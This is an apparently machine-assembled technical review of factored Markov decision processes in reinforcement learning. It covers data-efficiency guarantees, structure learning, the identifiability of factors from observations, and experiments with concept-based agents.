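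Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, measured how much data known factors save when an agent has to guarantee its performance. Their method uses recorded runs to estimate a range for each transition probability, then finds the policy with the best return under the least favourable probabilities within those ranges. The guarantee holds with 99.99 per cent confidence. A factored model has fewer probabilities to estimate, so each can have a narrower range at the same overall confidence. On an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the factored method needed 60,000 runs to match the guarantee the unfactored method reached after 1,000,000. It needed 100,000 with a cruder rule for combining the factors' ranges, which allows combinations of probabilities that no pair of factors could produce.

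### Guarantees when the dependencies are unknown

The agent in these results knows each factor's parents from the start. Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007) removed this assumption in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*. They prove that their agent learns the parents efficiently during a single long run without resets. The method relies on the fact that once the agent knows the values of a factor's true parents, no other factor helps predict that factor's next value.

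Rosenberg and Mansour build a test from the same fact. In the ring of four computers, a working machine's chance of staying up is 0.95 or 0.475, depending on the machine before it. Suppose the agent wrongly proposes machines 3 and 4 as the parents of machine 3. From its data on steps when both are working, it estimates a single probability between 0.475 and 0.95. When it splits the same data by the status of machine 2, it gets about 0.95 in one part and 0.475 in the other. The estimates differ, so the proposed set is missing a parent and the agent discards it. The true set passes every such comparison with high probability. A wrong set may also pass, but only if its predictions are close to the true ones, so it does little harm. At each stage the agent plans with whichever remaining sets give the highest predicted reward.

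When the parents are unknown, the regret bound is (n choose m) × √L times larger, where n is the number of factors (counting the action as one), m is the number of parents and L is the number of combinations of parent values. In the ten-factor example, n is 11, m is 3 and L is 20, so the bound is about 740 times larger, which would eliminate the advantage over a single list. With m fixed, though, the increase is only polynomial in n, while the number of states doubles with each added factor.

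The bound may also be looser than necessary, and Rosenberg and Mansour leave open whether it needs the factor (n choose m). When they tested the algorithm on the ring of four computers, it eliminated the incorrect parent sets and had about the same regret as an algorithm that was given the parents. Its regret was far lower than that of an algorithm that ignored the factors.

Dependencies can also vary from state to state. Two pool balls on opposite sides of a table move independently, but when they collide, each ball's motion depends on the other's. A factored MDP has to list each ball as a parent of the other everywhere, even though they rarely touch. Pitis and colleagues instead divide the state–action space into m regions, each with its own pattern of dependencies. The bound from the example then applies to each region, and the total data requirement grows roughly in proportion to m.

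The result is useful only if there are few regions. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the number of regions could grow exponentially with the number of factors k, and argue that the saving would still be exponential. They count k2ᵏ possible dependency patterns, but there are 2 to the power k², or about 10³⁰ for ten factors, because each of the k factors may or may not influence each of the k next values. If even a small fraction of these patterns occurred, every state would be its own region and factoring would save nothing. The saving therefore depends on interactions being rare, as they are between most pool balls at most moments.

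### What a single partition can guarantee

Guarantees also exist for learning a single partition. In a block MDP, the agent sees images and has to learn which hidden state each one comes from. Du and colleagues do this by training a network to guess, from each new image, which state and action came before it. Images from the same hidden state produce the same guesses on average, so the algorithm can group images by their guesses and use the groups as labels for the next step. The experience it needs grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, the number of actions and the episode length, and also depends on the size of the family of decoders it searches.

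This method requires hidden states to be distinguishable by what came before them. If chance alone decides whether the agent next meets a wall or a door, the two have the same history, so the algorithm can't separate them. Du and colleagues show that deterministic transitions always satisfy this requirement.

Block MDP theory gives data guarantees that do not depend on the number of possible images, but they still depend on the number of hidden states, which can be exponential in the number of factors. In the ten-factor world, an agent with a camera could face 1,024 hidden states, and its guarantee would scale with that number even though the world's dynamics take only 200 numbers to describe.

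Partitions can also transfer between tasks. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) compares two ways of choosing a partition. A reward-maximising partition merges states as long as the agent can still find the best policy. A reward-predictive partition merges states only if the agent can still predict the rewards that follow any sequence of actions.

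The first example is a grid of 3 × 3 squares in which the agent gains a reward for entering the right-hand column. The best policy is always to go right, so a reward-maximising partition can give all nine squares the same label. A reward-predictive partition needs three labels, one per column, because the reward depends on the column the agent starts from. If a second task rewards a different column and has a barrier in a different place, the three labels still work, and the agent only has to learn a new policy over them. The single label doesn't work for the second task, because the agent has to know its column to decide whether to go left or right.

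The comparison didn't depend on any particular learning algorithm. Lehnert and colleagues listed every way of partitioning nine states, scored each partition on one task and tried the best 5 per cent on other tasks. They ran this test on column worlds like the one above, on 100 randomly generated tasks that shared a hidden three-label partition, and on grids where walls and rewards moved. In every case, the partitions that best predicted rewards in the first task led to more reward in later tasks than the partitions that had produced the most reward in the first task. The advantage shrank in the grids with moving walls when the partition could have only three labels, because an agent there needs to know its exact position.

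This transfer works without factors, across tasks that differ in both rewards and transitions, because the tasks share one partition. Labels for columns don't help when rewards depend on rows, and an agent that needs both needs a partition with nine labels again. Lehnert and colleagues also let an agent keep several partitions and infer which one suits a new task, but the agent chooses between whole partitions and doesn't combine parts of them.

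### Values and policies do not inherit the factors

A factored model doesn't guarantee a factored value function. If the administrator of the four computers earns a point at each step for every working machine, the reward is a sum with one term per machine. But machine 1's status at the next step depends on machines 1 and 4, its status two steps ahead also depends on machine 3, and its status three steps ahead depends on all four. The long-run value of a state therefore depends on the whole ring, and an exact table of values must cover all 16 combinations. Koller and Parr made this general point in 1999 and proposed approximating the value function by a sum of terms that each depend on only a few factors.

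Pitis and colleagues make the same argument with pool balls. Even when the balls are far apart and moving independently, planning a shot requires knowing where they will collide, so the best policy depends on all their positions. The policy can also depend on a combination of factors that never affect each other, which is why the table for 3 kinds and 4 positions still has 12 rows.

Whether this requires more data depends on how the agent learns. An agent with an accurate factored model can compute an action for each of the 1,024 states in the example without taking another step in the world. But planning with a factored model takes exponential time in the worst case, which is why Kearns and Koller assume a planner, as do Rosenberg and Mansour. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* avoids this assumption, but only for problems where the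 value function is a sum of suitable local terms.

Gomez and colleagues' agent learns its policy table from returns, so it has to try out every combination of concepts in each new task. The bounds for factored MDPs are of little use for such an agent. Pitis and colleagues get around this problem by using the factored model to generate transitions for combinations the agent has never met, then training its policy on both the generated and the real data.

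In some tasks the factors are useless unless the agent combines them. Suppose a robot carries a red or a blue key and stands at a red or a blue door. It should try the door if the colours match and walk away if they don't. If all four combinations are equally common, neither colour alone helps the robot choose, but the two together determine the right action, as in the exclusive-or pattern from logic.

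By the measure that Gomez and colleagues maximise, each factor alone carries 0 bits of information about the right action, and the pair carries 1 bit. If a method trained its classifiers one after another, learning the first factor would therefore not raise the score. Gomez and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring all the factors together.

A sum of separate terms can't represent the value of trying the door either. If the value were a key term plus a door term, the two matching combinations would have the same total value as the two mismatched ones. But trying the door is worth 1 in each matching case and 0 in each mismatched case.

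### Factorization Regret

*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) measures how much an agent loses by treating factors separately when it has to infer their values from noisy observations. An ideal observer keeps a probability for every combination of values. A naive observer keeps separate probabilities for each factor and interprets each observation by averaging over the other factors. Factorization Regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal observer's belief about the task-relevant factor to the naive observer's belief about it.

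A version of the key and door example shows how the difference arises. The robot now wants to know the door's colour and receives two reports, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. According to the first, the key and the door match. According to the second, the key is red. The ideal observer concludes that the door is red with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The naive observer learns nothing about the door from the first report, because a match is equally likely for either colour of door, and learns only about the key from the second, so its belief stays at 0.5. Factorization Regret is therefore about 0.32 bits. It was zero after the first report, when both observers gave the door an even chance of being red. Schwarcz proves that the two observers always agree about the relevant factor after one observation, so a gap can appear only from the second observation on.

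To study this gap, Schwarcz built a family of tasks called the Cognitive Gridworld, which has no physical grid. At the start of each episode, the environment randomly gives each relevant factor one of ten values, which then stay fixed. The agent receives 30 observations of five yes-or-no readings each. The probability of each reading depends on the combination of factor values, through numbers that describe how each pair of factors interacts. At the end, the agent has to name the value of one randomly chosen factor. With one relevant factor, the two observers are identical. As the number of relevant factors grows, both become less accurate, and the naive observer falls further behind.

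In the first experiment, Schwarcz trained two kinds of recurrent network, which carry a memory from one observation to the next. Both received the interaction numbers and learned to match the ideal observer's beliefs. Training could change all the connections in one network, but only the layer that reads out the answer in the other, an echo state network, whose recurrent connections were random and fixed. The fully trained network reached the ideal observer's accuracy, while the echo state network levelled off at exactly the naive observer's accuracy. With a single factor, the two networks were equally accurate.

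The gap persisted when Schwarcz gave the echo state network 10,000 units, so that it had as many trainable connections as a fully trained network with 200 units. It also persisted when the echo state network could update a belief over all combinations. The main comparison averages five training runs, but the three-factor version used only one.

In a sizeable group of episodes with two factors, the naive observer's and the echo state network's belief in the correct value fell below chance as evidence accumulated, because their errors on each observation went in the same direction. Both were also overconfident, increasingly so with more factors. Schwarcz compares this to hallucination.

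The first experiment shows that a network can learn to combine factors when it receives the interactions and a perfect teaching signal. The second experiment gives the agent neither. The environment contains 500 factors, two of which are relevant in any episode, and each factor has a set of vectors that determines how it interacts with the others. The agent knows which two are relevant but not their vectors. It makes one guess per episode, and its only feedback is whether the guess was right.

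A classifier infers the factors' values using the current estimates of their vectors. A generator then predicts the observations from those values, and the system uses the prediction errors to improve the vectors. The classifier and generator depend on each other, so the system has to build up both together.

To test generalisation, Schwarcz set aside 50 factors. During training, at most one of them appeared in any episode, and the agent never had to name it. The test episodes paired these held-out factors with each other. The agent came to name their values accurately, so it had learned how two factors interact without seeing them together in training. This extends combinatorial generalisation from new combinations of values to new combinations of factors.

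With fewer than about 500 factors in the environment, the agent learned the training factors but failed on the held-out ones. With more, learning on the training factors slowed and then suddenly recovered, and performance on the held-out factors rose with it. Schwarcz also found that learning was much less reliable when the vectors were adjusted using the classifier's errors instead of the generator's.

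In a third experiment, a controller chose the values of both factors to try to produce a particular observation. Schwarcz trained it only on the generator's predictions, without interaction with the environment. It did about as well as a controller trained with the true probabilities. Its policy covered all 10 × 10 combinations of values, so even here the factors shortened the model but not the policy.

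The computation needed for exact inference over combinations of factors grows exponentially with the number of relevant factors. Schwarcz tested the interaction-learning system with only two relevant factors and doesn't know whether it would work with more. Schwarcz considers the most pressing limitation to be the assumption that the relevant factors are known in advance.

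## Proofs about whether the factors can be recovered from data

The benefits described so far assume that the agent already has the right factors. An agent that receives only camera images must first learn them. More experience helps it do so only if the factors are identifiable, meaning that the data and some stated assumptions rule out every other set. Two sets count as the same if they differ only in the names or the scale of each factor's values, since "class 2" works as well as "wall" as a label.

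### Scrambled codes get the same score

The training objective of Gomez and colleagues, I(s; a | z, c), depends on the classifiers only through which states they assign to the same tuple z. Swapping the names of the tuples doesn't change the objective, because each group of states still carries the same information about the action. The same holds for the penalty on detail and the term that rewards predicting the next concept, as long as both are computed on the whole tuple.

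Take an agent that faces either a wall or a target, on its left or on its right. Three yes-or-no variables split these four situations into two pairs:

| Situation | Kind | Position | Mixed variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall on the left | wall | left | A |
| Wall on the right | wall | right | B |
| Target on the left | target | left | B |
| Target on the right | target | right | A |

Any two of the three variables are enough to distinguish all four situations, so three codes have the same score, and only one of them consists of kind and position.

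The wrong codes fail on new combinations. Suppose training includes every situation except a target on the right. The mixed classifier has learned A from walls on the left and B from the other two situations, but this training doesn't determine that a target on the right is an A.

With 3 kinds and 4 positions, there are 12!/(3! × 4!) = 3,326,400 distinct codes, counting codes that differ only in the names of their classes as one. Only one code is right. One classifier tracks kind perfectly in 576 of the codes, but in 575 of those, the other classifier's classes mean different positions for different kinds. For example, class 1 might cover walls on the left and targets behind. A researcher who confirms that the kind classifier works therefore learns little about the position classifier.

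The tasks enter the objective only through the policies' action probabilities, and every code that groups the states into the same cells preserves those probabilities equally well. The tasks therefore don't favor one such code over another, although Gomez and colleagues expect them to separate the factors.

The network may break the tie because it learns some distinctions more easily than others. The mixed variable is the exclusive-or of kind and position. If the early layers already respond to an object's colour and its place in the image, the last layer can read off kind or position directly, while the mixed variable takes more processing. Training may then reach the simple code first. This depends on the images, since the mixed variable would be easier to learn if only walls on the left and targets on the right happened to be brightly lit.

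Uncertainty can also break the tie, because each classifier produces its own probabilities. Suppose an image leaves the agent unsure whether a wall is on the left or the right. A code of kind and position gives "wall" with certainty and splits the position evenly, which covers exactly the two real possibilities. A code of position and the mixed variable splits both evenly, so multiplying them gives each of the four situations a probability of a quarter, and half the probability goes to targets. That code loses information about the action, and training would tend to move away from it. The code of kind and the mixed variable loses nothing here, because it can give "wall" with certainty and split the mixed variable evenly between A and B. It loses information only if the agent sometimes confuses walls with targets as well.

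### Rotations and the impossibility theorem

The same tie arises for continuous factors, such as an object's distance and brightness. Suppose two factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², so it stays the same if we rotate the axes. After a turn of 45 degrees, the coordinates are

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

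u and v are also independent and normal, but each mixes both factors. Any set of images that z₁ and z₂ could have generated could equally well have come from u and v.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent continuous factors, whether or not they are normally distributed, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions that mix all the factors and leave their joint distribution unchanged. A learner that has only images can't tell the original factors from the mixed ones, however many images it has.

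One way to build such a function is to stretch each factor until it follows a normal distribution, rotate, and then undo the stretching. Suppose brightness and position are both uniform between 0 and 1, and an object has brightness 0.5 and position 0.84. The stretching turns these into 0 and 1, the rotation turns them into 0.71 and −0.71, and undoing the stretching gives 0.76 and 0.24. Doing this for every object produces two new variables that are also independent and uniform, but a change in brightness alone changes both of them.

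The theorem covers only factors independent of one another, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend further. They also point out that the result would not surprise specialists in independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of separating a mixed signal into its independent sources. Researchers had known since 1994 that the sources can be identified if they are not normally distributed and the mixing is linear, and since 1999 that they generally cannot be identified if the mixing is nonlinear.

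At the time, many researchers hoped to learn disentangled representations from images alone. They usually used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Several variants added a penalty that pushes these numbers towards independence. Locatello and colleagues trained six variants at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require the true factors.

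The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another set of images. The penalties made the sampled codes uncorrelated, but people normally use the average code for each image, and for most methods those averages became more correlated as the penalty grew. Higher scores also didn't seem to let a later model learn from fewer examples. This result is relevant to transfer as well as identifiability, although the later tasks were prediction problems and not reinforcement learning.

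The theorem rules out only a method that works on every possible data set. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, which leads some models to the right solution. Large differences between seeds suggest that the models of that period had only a weak preference for this solution. Extra information is the more promising route for a reinforcement-learning agent, because the agent observes sequences rather than isolated images and has access to its own actions.

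### Side variables and time

Nonlinear ICA becomes solvable if the learner also observes a suitable side variable, such as which of two rooms an image comes from. The method, developed by Hyvärinen and colleagues in 2019, assumes that the factors are independent within each setting of the side variable. To see why this helps in the rotation example, suppose that both factors have variance 1 in the first room, as before, but z₁ has variance 4 in the second. The factors are still independent in the second room, but u and v now have a correlation of 0.6, so a learner that requires independence in both rooms can reject the rotated code.

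The side variable has to affect the factors differently. If both variances rise to 4 in the second room, u and v remain independent and the rotation still can't be ruled out. The same is true if the second room only shifts the average of z₁. Ruling out every nonlinear scramble, not only rotations, requires more settings of the side variable and factor distributions that vary more richly across them.

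The previous state can serve as the side variable, because an agent can test whether the next values of two factors are independent given that state. But *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) points out that a model of how states change can also be rotated without losing accuracy. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both keep 90 per cent of their value from one step to the next and receive equal amounts of fresh noise. Then the rotated factors u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 follow the same rule, and sequences are no more informative than single images. Sequences can identify factors that change in different ways. If z₂ keeps only 50 per cent, with enough noise to hold its variance at 1, the next values of u and v have a correlation of about −0.6 given the previous state.

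Suppose there are two discrete factors, the kind of object in view and its position, which change independently at each step with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The mixed variable changes when exactly one of them does, so it changes with probability 0.42. If it were independent of kind, it would change together with kind in 4.2 per cent of steps, but the true figure is 6 per cent. Enough data will therefore rule out the code that uses kind and the mixed variable as its factors. If position changed with probability 0.5, however, the mixed variable would change half the time whether or not kind changed, and the wrong code would fit the data perfectly.

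Arnal and colleagues prove that an estimator can exploit such differences without knowing the factors in advance. It first estimates the full table of outcomes without using any factors. It then fits every possible factorisation, discards those too far from the full table, and keeps the remaining one that needs the least data. It predicts as accurately as if it had known that factorisation in advance.

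The theorem requires every wrong factorisation to differ from the truth by more than some margin ω, measured in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the example, ω can be at most 0.036. The guarantee also holds only when the error is below ω divided by the square root of N log₂ N, where N is the number of entries in the full table. That threshold is 0.0045 for the four situations, and some 4,600 times smaller than ω for ten yes-or-no factors. An agent that can predict so accurately has already collected enough data to fill in the full table, so the guarantee comes too late to help an agent that needs factors because it has little data. The estimator also cannot distinguish between factorisations that fit equally well and are equally complex. This does not harm prediction, but it can prevent an agent from recognising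 a wall in a new place.

### Actions that change few factors

An agent can do more than watch, and its actions often affect only a few things at once. This suggests choosing the code in which each action changes as few variables as possible. Suppose the agent has one action that changes only the position of what it faces, and another that changes only the kind. The number of variables that change depends on the code:

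| Code | Action that changes position | Action that changes kind | Action that changes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and position | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kind and mixed variable | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Position and mixed variable | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the position action alone, two codes tie. With both single-factor actions, the rule selects only the code made of kind and position. If the agent's only action changes both factors at once, the rule selects a wrong code, as the last column shows. This can easily happen to an agent whose gaze jumps from a wall on its left to a target on its right.

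Assuming that each action changes only a few factors also rules out some scrambled codes that assuming independence can't. If an action shifts z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ alone, the rotated coordinates u and v remain independent of each other, but both shift by 0.71, so the effect is no longer sparse.

According to Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, Lachapelle and colleagues proved identifiability in 2022 and 2024 for worlds where actions affect few factors and factors depend on few others. In causal representation learning, which studies hidden factors that cause one another, Varici and colleagues proved identifiability in 2024 for interventions on one factor at a time. These factors need not be independent. In the ring of four computers, giving machine 3 a better power supply changes the status of the whole ring in the long run, but it changes only that machine's rule. A learner can therefore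 look for the code in which each intervention changes a single rule. The 2025 theorem of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, which concerns factors that the agent can control separately, is a special case of these results.

The methods need a record of the agent's actions and, for each factor, some action that affects it differently from doing nothing. An agent can't use these methods to separate the weather from the time of day, since it influences neither. If the record lacks actions, as in video of someone else's behaviour, the learner may not be able to tell what the agent controls from what moves independently of it.

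A less ambitious goal is to recover groups of factors. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023) sorts hidden variables into four groups, according to whether the agent can control them and whether they are relevant to the reward. It proves that the groups are identifiable for general nonlinear images, even when the hidden variables cause one another. This lets an agent ignore irrelevant background motion. The method doesn't separate the factors within a group, so a robot's position and speed, which are both controllable and relevant to its reward, may still be mixed together.

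### What block MDP theory identifies

Proofs already exist that an agent can recover the hidden states of a block MDP from images. Du and colleagues show that their algorithm's clusters of images match the true hidden states one for one, up to renaming and a small decoding error. Recovery up to renaming is enough for a single partition. According to Steier, the agent can then treat the problem as an ordinary MDP with the same number of states.

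Even a single partition isn't always unique. Suppose a wall appears in sunlight 80 per cent of the time and in shade the rest, with the light drawn afresh at each step and affecting nothing else. The wall could be one hidden state or two, and no amount of data can determine which. Misra and colleagues avoid the ambiguity with HOMER, an algorithm that merges two observations if they have the same possible pasts and the same possible futures. If chance decides whether a wall or a door appears in a given spot, HOMER keeps the two separate if they lead to different outcomes.

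HOMER finds these groups by contrastive learning. It trains a network to distinguish real transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation, from fake ones with a mismatched next observation. The network must assign each observation one of a small set of discrete labels, and the labels that best separate real transitions from fake ones are the groups HOMER needs. In one test, HOMER consistently found a nearly optimal policy, while random search would have found the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

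None of this recovers factors. If each hidden state is one of 3 kinds in one of 4 positions, HOMER can learn labels for the 12 states, but the labels are arbitrary and don't determine which of the 3,326,400 ways of writing them as pairs is correct.

### FactoRL

In *Provable Rich Observation Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Latent States*, Misra, Liu and colleagues study the case where the agent receives images and the hidden state consists of factors. Their algorithm, FactoRL, uses contrastive learning to determine how the factors generate the observations, and builds a factored state space from the result.

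If each part of the observation, for example each pixel, reflects one factor, such an algorithm can start by grouping the pixels that reflect the same factor. Pixels in the same group vary together, and a classifier can detect this. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.5, and two pixels are bright exactly when it is on. A real pair, with both pixels taken from one image, always matches. A fake pair, with the pixels taken from different images, matches only half the time. The best classifier can therefore tell real pairs from fake ones with 75 per cent accuracy. If the two pixels reflect unrelated factors, it does no better than 50 per cent.

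Pixels from different factors may also vary together because the factors share an earlier cause. In the ring of four computers, two machines may have failed because the same neighbour failed earlier. The next values of different factors are independent once the action and the values of the relevant parents are fixed, so the test should compare only images that follow the same action and the same parent values. If each factor has two parents, a pair of factors has at most four, with at most 16 combinations of yes-or-no values. An agent with ten yes-or-no factors therefore does not have to revisit each of its 1,024 states.

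To hold the parents fixed, the agent has to recognise them, which calls for working forward through the episode. It can use the decoders for one time step to set up the tests for the next:

1. Collect images that follow known values of the earlier factors and a known action.
2. Test pairs of pixels and put those that vary together in one group.
3. For each group, train a decoder that reads the factor's value from those pixels alone, by the same kind of contrast that HOMER applies to whole images.
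4. Use the decoded values to work out each factor's parents and transition probabilities, as in a factored MDP whose factors are visible.
5. Plan policies that reach the combinations of values needed for the following step.

The agent ends up with one decoder per factor, and the arrangement of the pixels determines which code to choose among those that otherwise fit the data equally well. The mixed variable from the first example would need pixels that depend on it alone, and there are none if some pixels show the kind of object and others show its position.

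FactoRL's data requirement grows polynomially with the number of factors, while HOMER's grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, which is over a billion for 30 yes-or-no factors. FactoRL's running time is also polynomial if the agent has an efficient planner.

The size of the observation has very little effect on the amount of data needed, probably because the chance that a given pairwise test goes wrong shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. The data needed to get every test right therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. An 84 × 84 image has about 25 million pairs of pixels. Doubling its height and width multiplies the pairs by 16 but raises the data requirement by only about 13 per cent, if the agent accepts a 1 per cent risk of any error.

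These guarantees assume that the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden state. The pixel tests also require three other conditions. First, the factors must vary randomly. If a lamp always comes on after a given action, its pixels are constant and the classifier has nothing to detect. Second, any two pixels that share a factor must be statistically dependent. If the lamp's state appeared only in whether two flickering pixels matched, those pixels could be independent of each other, and the test would separate them. Third, the agent must be able to reach the combinations of factor values it needs with reasonable probability. With ten factors that are each on or off with equal probability, independently of the others, any particular setting of four of them has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a full state.

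The hardest condition to meet with a moving camera is that each pixel reflects only one factor. A machine with one indicator light per component meets it. But when an Ant has a wall on its left, the left side of its image shows the wall's colour, and if the wall were on the right, the right side would show it instead. The same pixels therefore depend on both the kind of object and its position, so the "wall" and "left" factors that Gomez and colleagues hoped to separate do not meet the condition.

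## Experiments in which the factors are supplied

Proofs that factors can be recovered rely on assumptions that may not hold for a robot with a moving camera, so many experimenters supply the factors instead. A person labels them, a program reads them from the simulator's memory, or a perception network learns to pick out objects before the agent starts its tasks. These experiments can measure how much the right factors help an agent, but they can't show that the agent would have found them itself.

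Ideally, an experiment would measure the gain from supplying factors by comparing the agent that has them with one that gets the same information in one piece and learns in the same way. Few experiments make this comparison, because the agent with factors usually also has something else, such as a planner, hand-written rules or a different network.

### Planning with labelled attributes

Zhang, Lerer and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Planning with Attributes*, worked with yes-or-no attributes such as "the blue block is on top of the yellow block". Their main test world has four coloured blocks on a 3 × 3 grid, and each action drops one block on one square. The researchers chose 36 attributes that describe the blocks' relative positions and supplied images with the correct values. The agent then learns in three stages:

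1. A network learns to read the attributes from an image.
2. The agent explores and records every change it sees from one set of attribute values to another.
3. It practises making these changes and records how often each attempt succeeds.

This produces a graph in which each node is a set of attribute values and each link has a success rate. To reach a distant goal, the agent finds the path whose success rates have the highest product, heads for the first node on it, and plans again if it ends up somewhere else. In the block world, every training episode lasted a single action, while the test tasks usually took three to eight.

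| Task | Success with the attribute graph (%) | Best agent without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, random arrangement | 66.7 | 17.0 |
| Blocks, one stack in a set order | 98.5 | 4.6 |
| Blocks, only 70% of the goal's attributes given | 63.5 | 18.8 |
| Setting four switches to given colours | 83.1 | 33.3 |
| Collecting resources and crafting an item | 99.8 | 51.5 |
| StarCraft, building units (small version) | 31.7 | 18.9 |
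| StarCraft, building units (large version) | 35.2 | 2.3 |

The gap between agents with and without the graph mostly reflects the value of planning. One agent without the graph, a network that predicts the action leading from an image to a set of attributes, solved 100 per cent of one-step block tasks and 9.1 per cent of the longer ones. Some of the agents without the graph had practised on the long tasks, which makes the gap more impressive.

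The graph does not use the factors. Each node stands for a whole combination of attribute values, so a planner with one label per combination could have built the same graph. The agent also learns nothing about one link from its experience with another. It solved 3 per cent of the long block tasks with 10,000 training examples, 47 per cent with 100,000, and 66.7 per cent with a million, when the graph had about 144,000 links. The attributes do help in stating goals, especially incomplete ones, and in training the network that detects them.

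The failures on long block tasks come mainly from states that share all their attributes but allow different moves. For example, if the red block is left of the blue and yellow ones, the agent can usually move it to their right, but not if they stand at the right-hand edge, which the attributes don't record. Single steps succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time, so eight in a row should succeed about 92 per cent of the time if nothing else went wrong. The success rates on the links help the agent avoid unreliable moves. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with simple counts from the exploration stage, success on the long tasks fell to 29.7 per cent.

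Zhang and colleagues leave discovering attributes to future work. They suggest starting from a few given attributes and treating unreliable links as a sign that some of the attributes need refining.

### Policies that see only concepts

A concept-based policy predicts a set of named concepts from the state, then chooses an action from those concepts alone. Researchers build such policies mainly so that people can understand and correct an agent, and secondarily for transfer. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert supplies a function that gives the true concept values, which in a game of tag might include the location of the nearest enemy.

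Supplying concepts this way requires their true values for every state the agent meets in training, which took 1 to 15 million labels in five simple games. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reached about the same reward with 300 to 5,000 labels. It alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, so that the labelled images come from situations the agent reaches as it improves. It also skips near-identical frames and collects labels where several copies of the concept network make different predictions.

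In the game DoorKey, the agent needs a key to get through a door. There are 12 concepts with 46 values in total, and 300 labelled images were enough for the agent to earn 99 per cent of the reward that an agent with perfect concepts earns. A single classifier with one label per combination of values would probably have needed more images, but Ye and colleagues didn't train one, so we don't know how many more.

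In another test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replaced the human labeller. The agents then earned 83 and 88 per cent of the maximum reward in two games but less than 25 per cent in the other three, where the concepts include speeds or positions with hundreds of possible values.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) compares concept-based agents with agents that learn from screen images on nine Atari games. For the concept-based agents, a program reads each object's position, size and colour from the game's memory, almost without error, and hand-written functions compute relations such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to act on these numbers, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree whose tests a person can follow. Averaged over three runs, the concept-based agents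 scored at least about as well as the image-based ones on all nine games and slightly better on five.

That is a modest gain for agents with nearly perfect perception, and they had other help too. The researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. In Skiing, agents with this guidance reached human scores, while those without it did worse than random play.

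The most useful result for transfer comes from Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 99 per cent. The concept-based agent learned to follow the paddle and largely ignore the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, this agent and the image-based one both fell to the level of random play. The concept-based agent had separate, correct factors for the ball and the paddle, but they almost always agreed in training, so nothing there favoured using the ball. The separate factors did make the mistake easy to see and repair. Deleting the opponent from the concepts produced agents that could play both versions.

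*CDE* (2025) points out another limit of earlier concept-based agents, which need a list of concepts in advance even though the useful concepts may change between environments.

### Choosing among candidate concepts

A person who doesn't know which concepts matter can propose many and let an algorithm choose among them. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) treats this choice as a state abstraction problem. Any set of yes-or-no concepts merges the states that have the same answer for every concept, and a good set merges states only if each action has a similar value in all of them.

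One example has four squares in a ring. Squares 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, and squares 2 and 4 give none. The agent can stay or move one square either way, and it may use only one of two concepts, "the number is even" or "the number is a multiple of 3". With the first, it can follow the best policy, which is to stay on odd squares and leave even ones. With the second, it can't tell squares 1, 2 and 4 apart, so the best it can do is keep moving until it reaches square 3, even from square 1, where it should stay. At a discount factor of 0.9, the average return is 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

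As with Abel's merging rule, the maximum loss grows in proportion to ε, the largest difference between the optimal values of the same action in two merged states. Raman and colleagues use a guarantee that puts the loss from any starting state at no more than

2ε / (1 − γ)²

In the ring, "even" gives ε = 0 and no loss. "Multiple of 3" gives ε = 1.9, because staying is worth 10 on square 1 and 8.1 on square 2. The formula allows a loss of 380, although no policy can earn more than 10 and the true loss is never above 0.9. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 0.05. It is therefore a reason to make ε small, but it is little help in predicting how a typical set of concepts will perform.

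The algorithm uses a policy for the task to estimate how much action values differ between states. It then looks for a fixed number of concepts that best separate the pairs of states with large differences, while also separating most pairs in which the policy acts differently. Selection therefore requires at least a rough solution to the task, and a new reward may call for different concepts.

For each environment, the researchers wrote a set of candidate concepts by hand, mostly thresholds on measured quantities, and kept a quarter of them. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they kept 3 of 12. With perfect concept values, their selection method earned 159 per cent more reward than the best of three simpler selection rules in CartPole, 28 per cent more in a grid world, 5 per cent more in Boxing and 44 per cent more in a simulation of insulin dosing. It did poorly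 in Pong, but did better there when networks had to predict the concepts from images.

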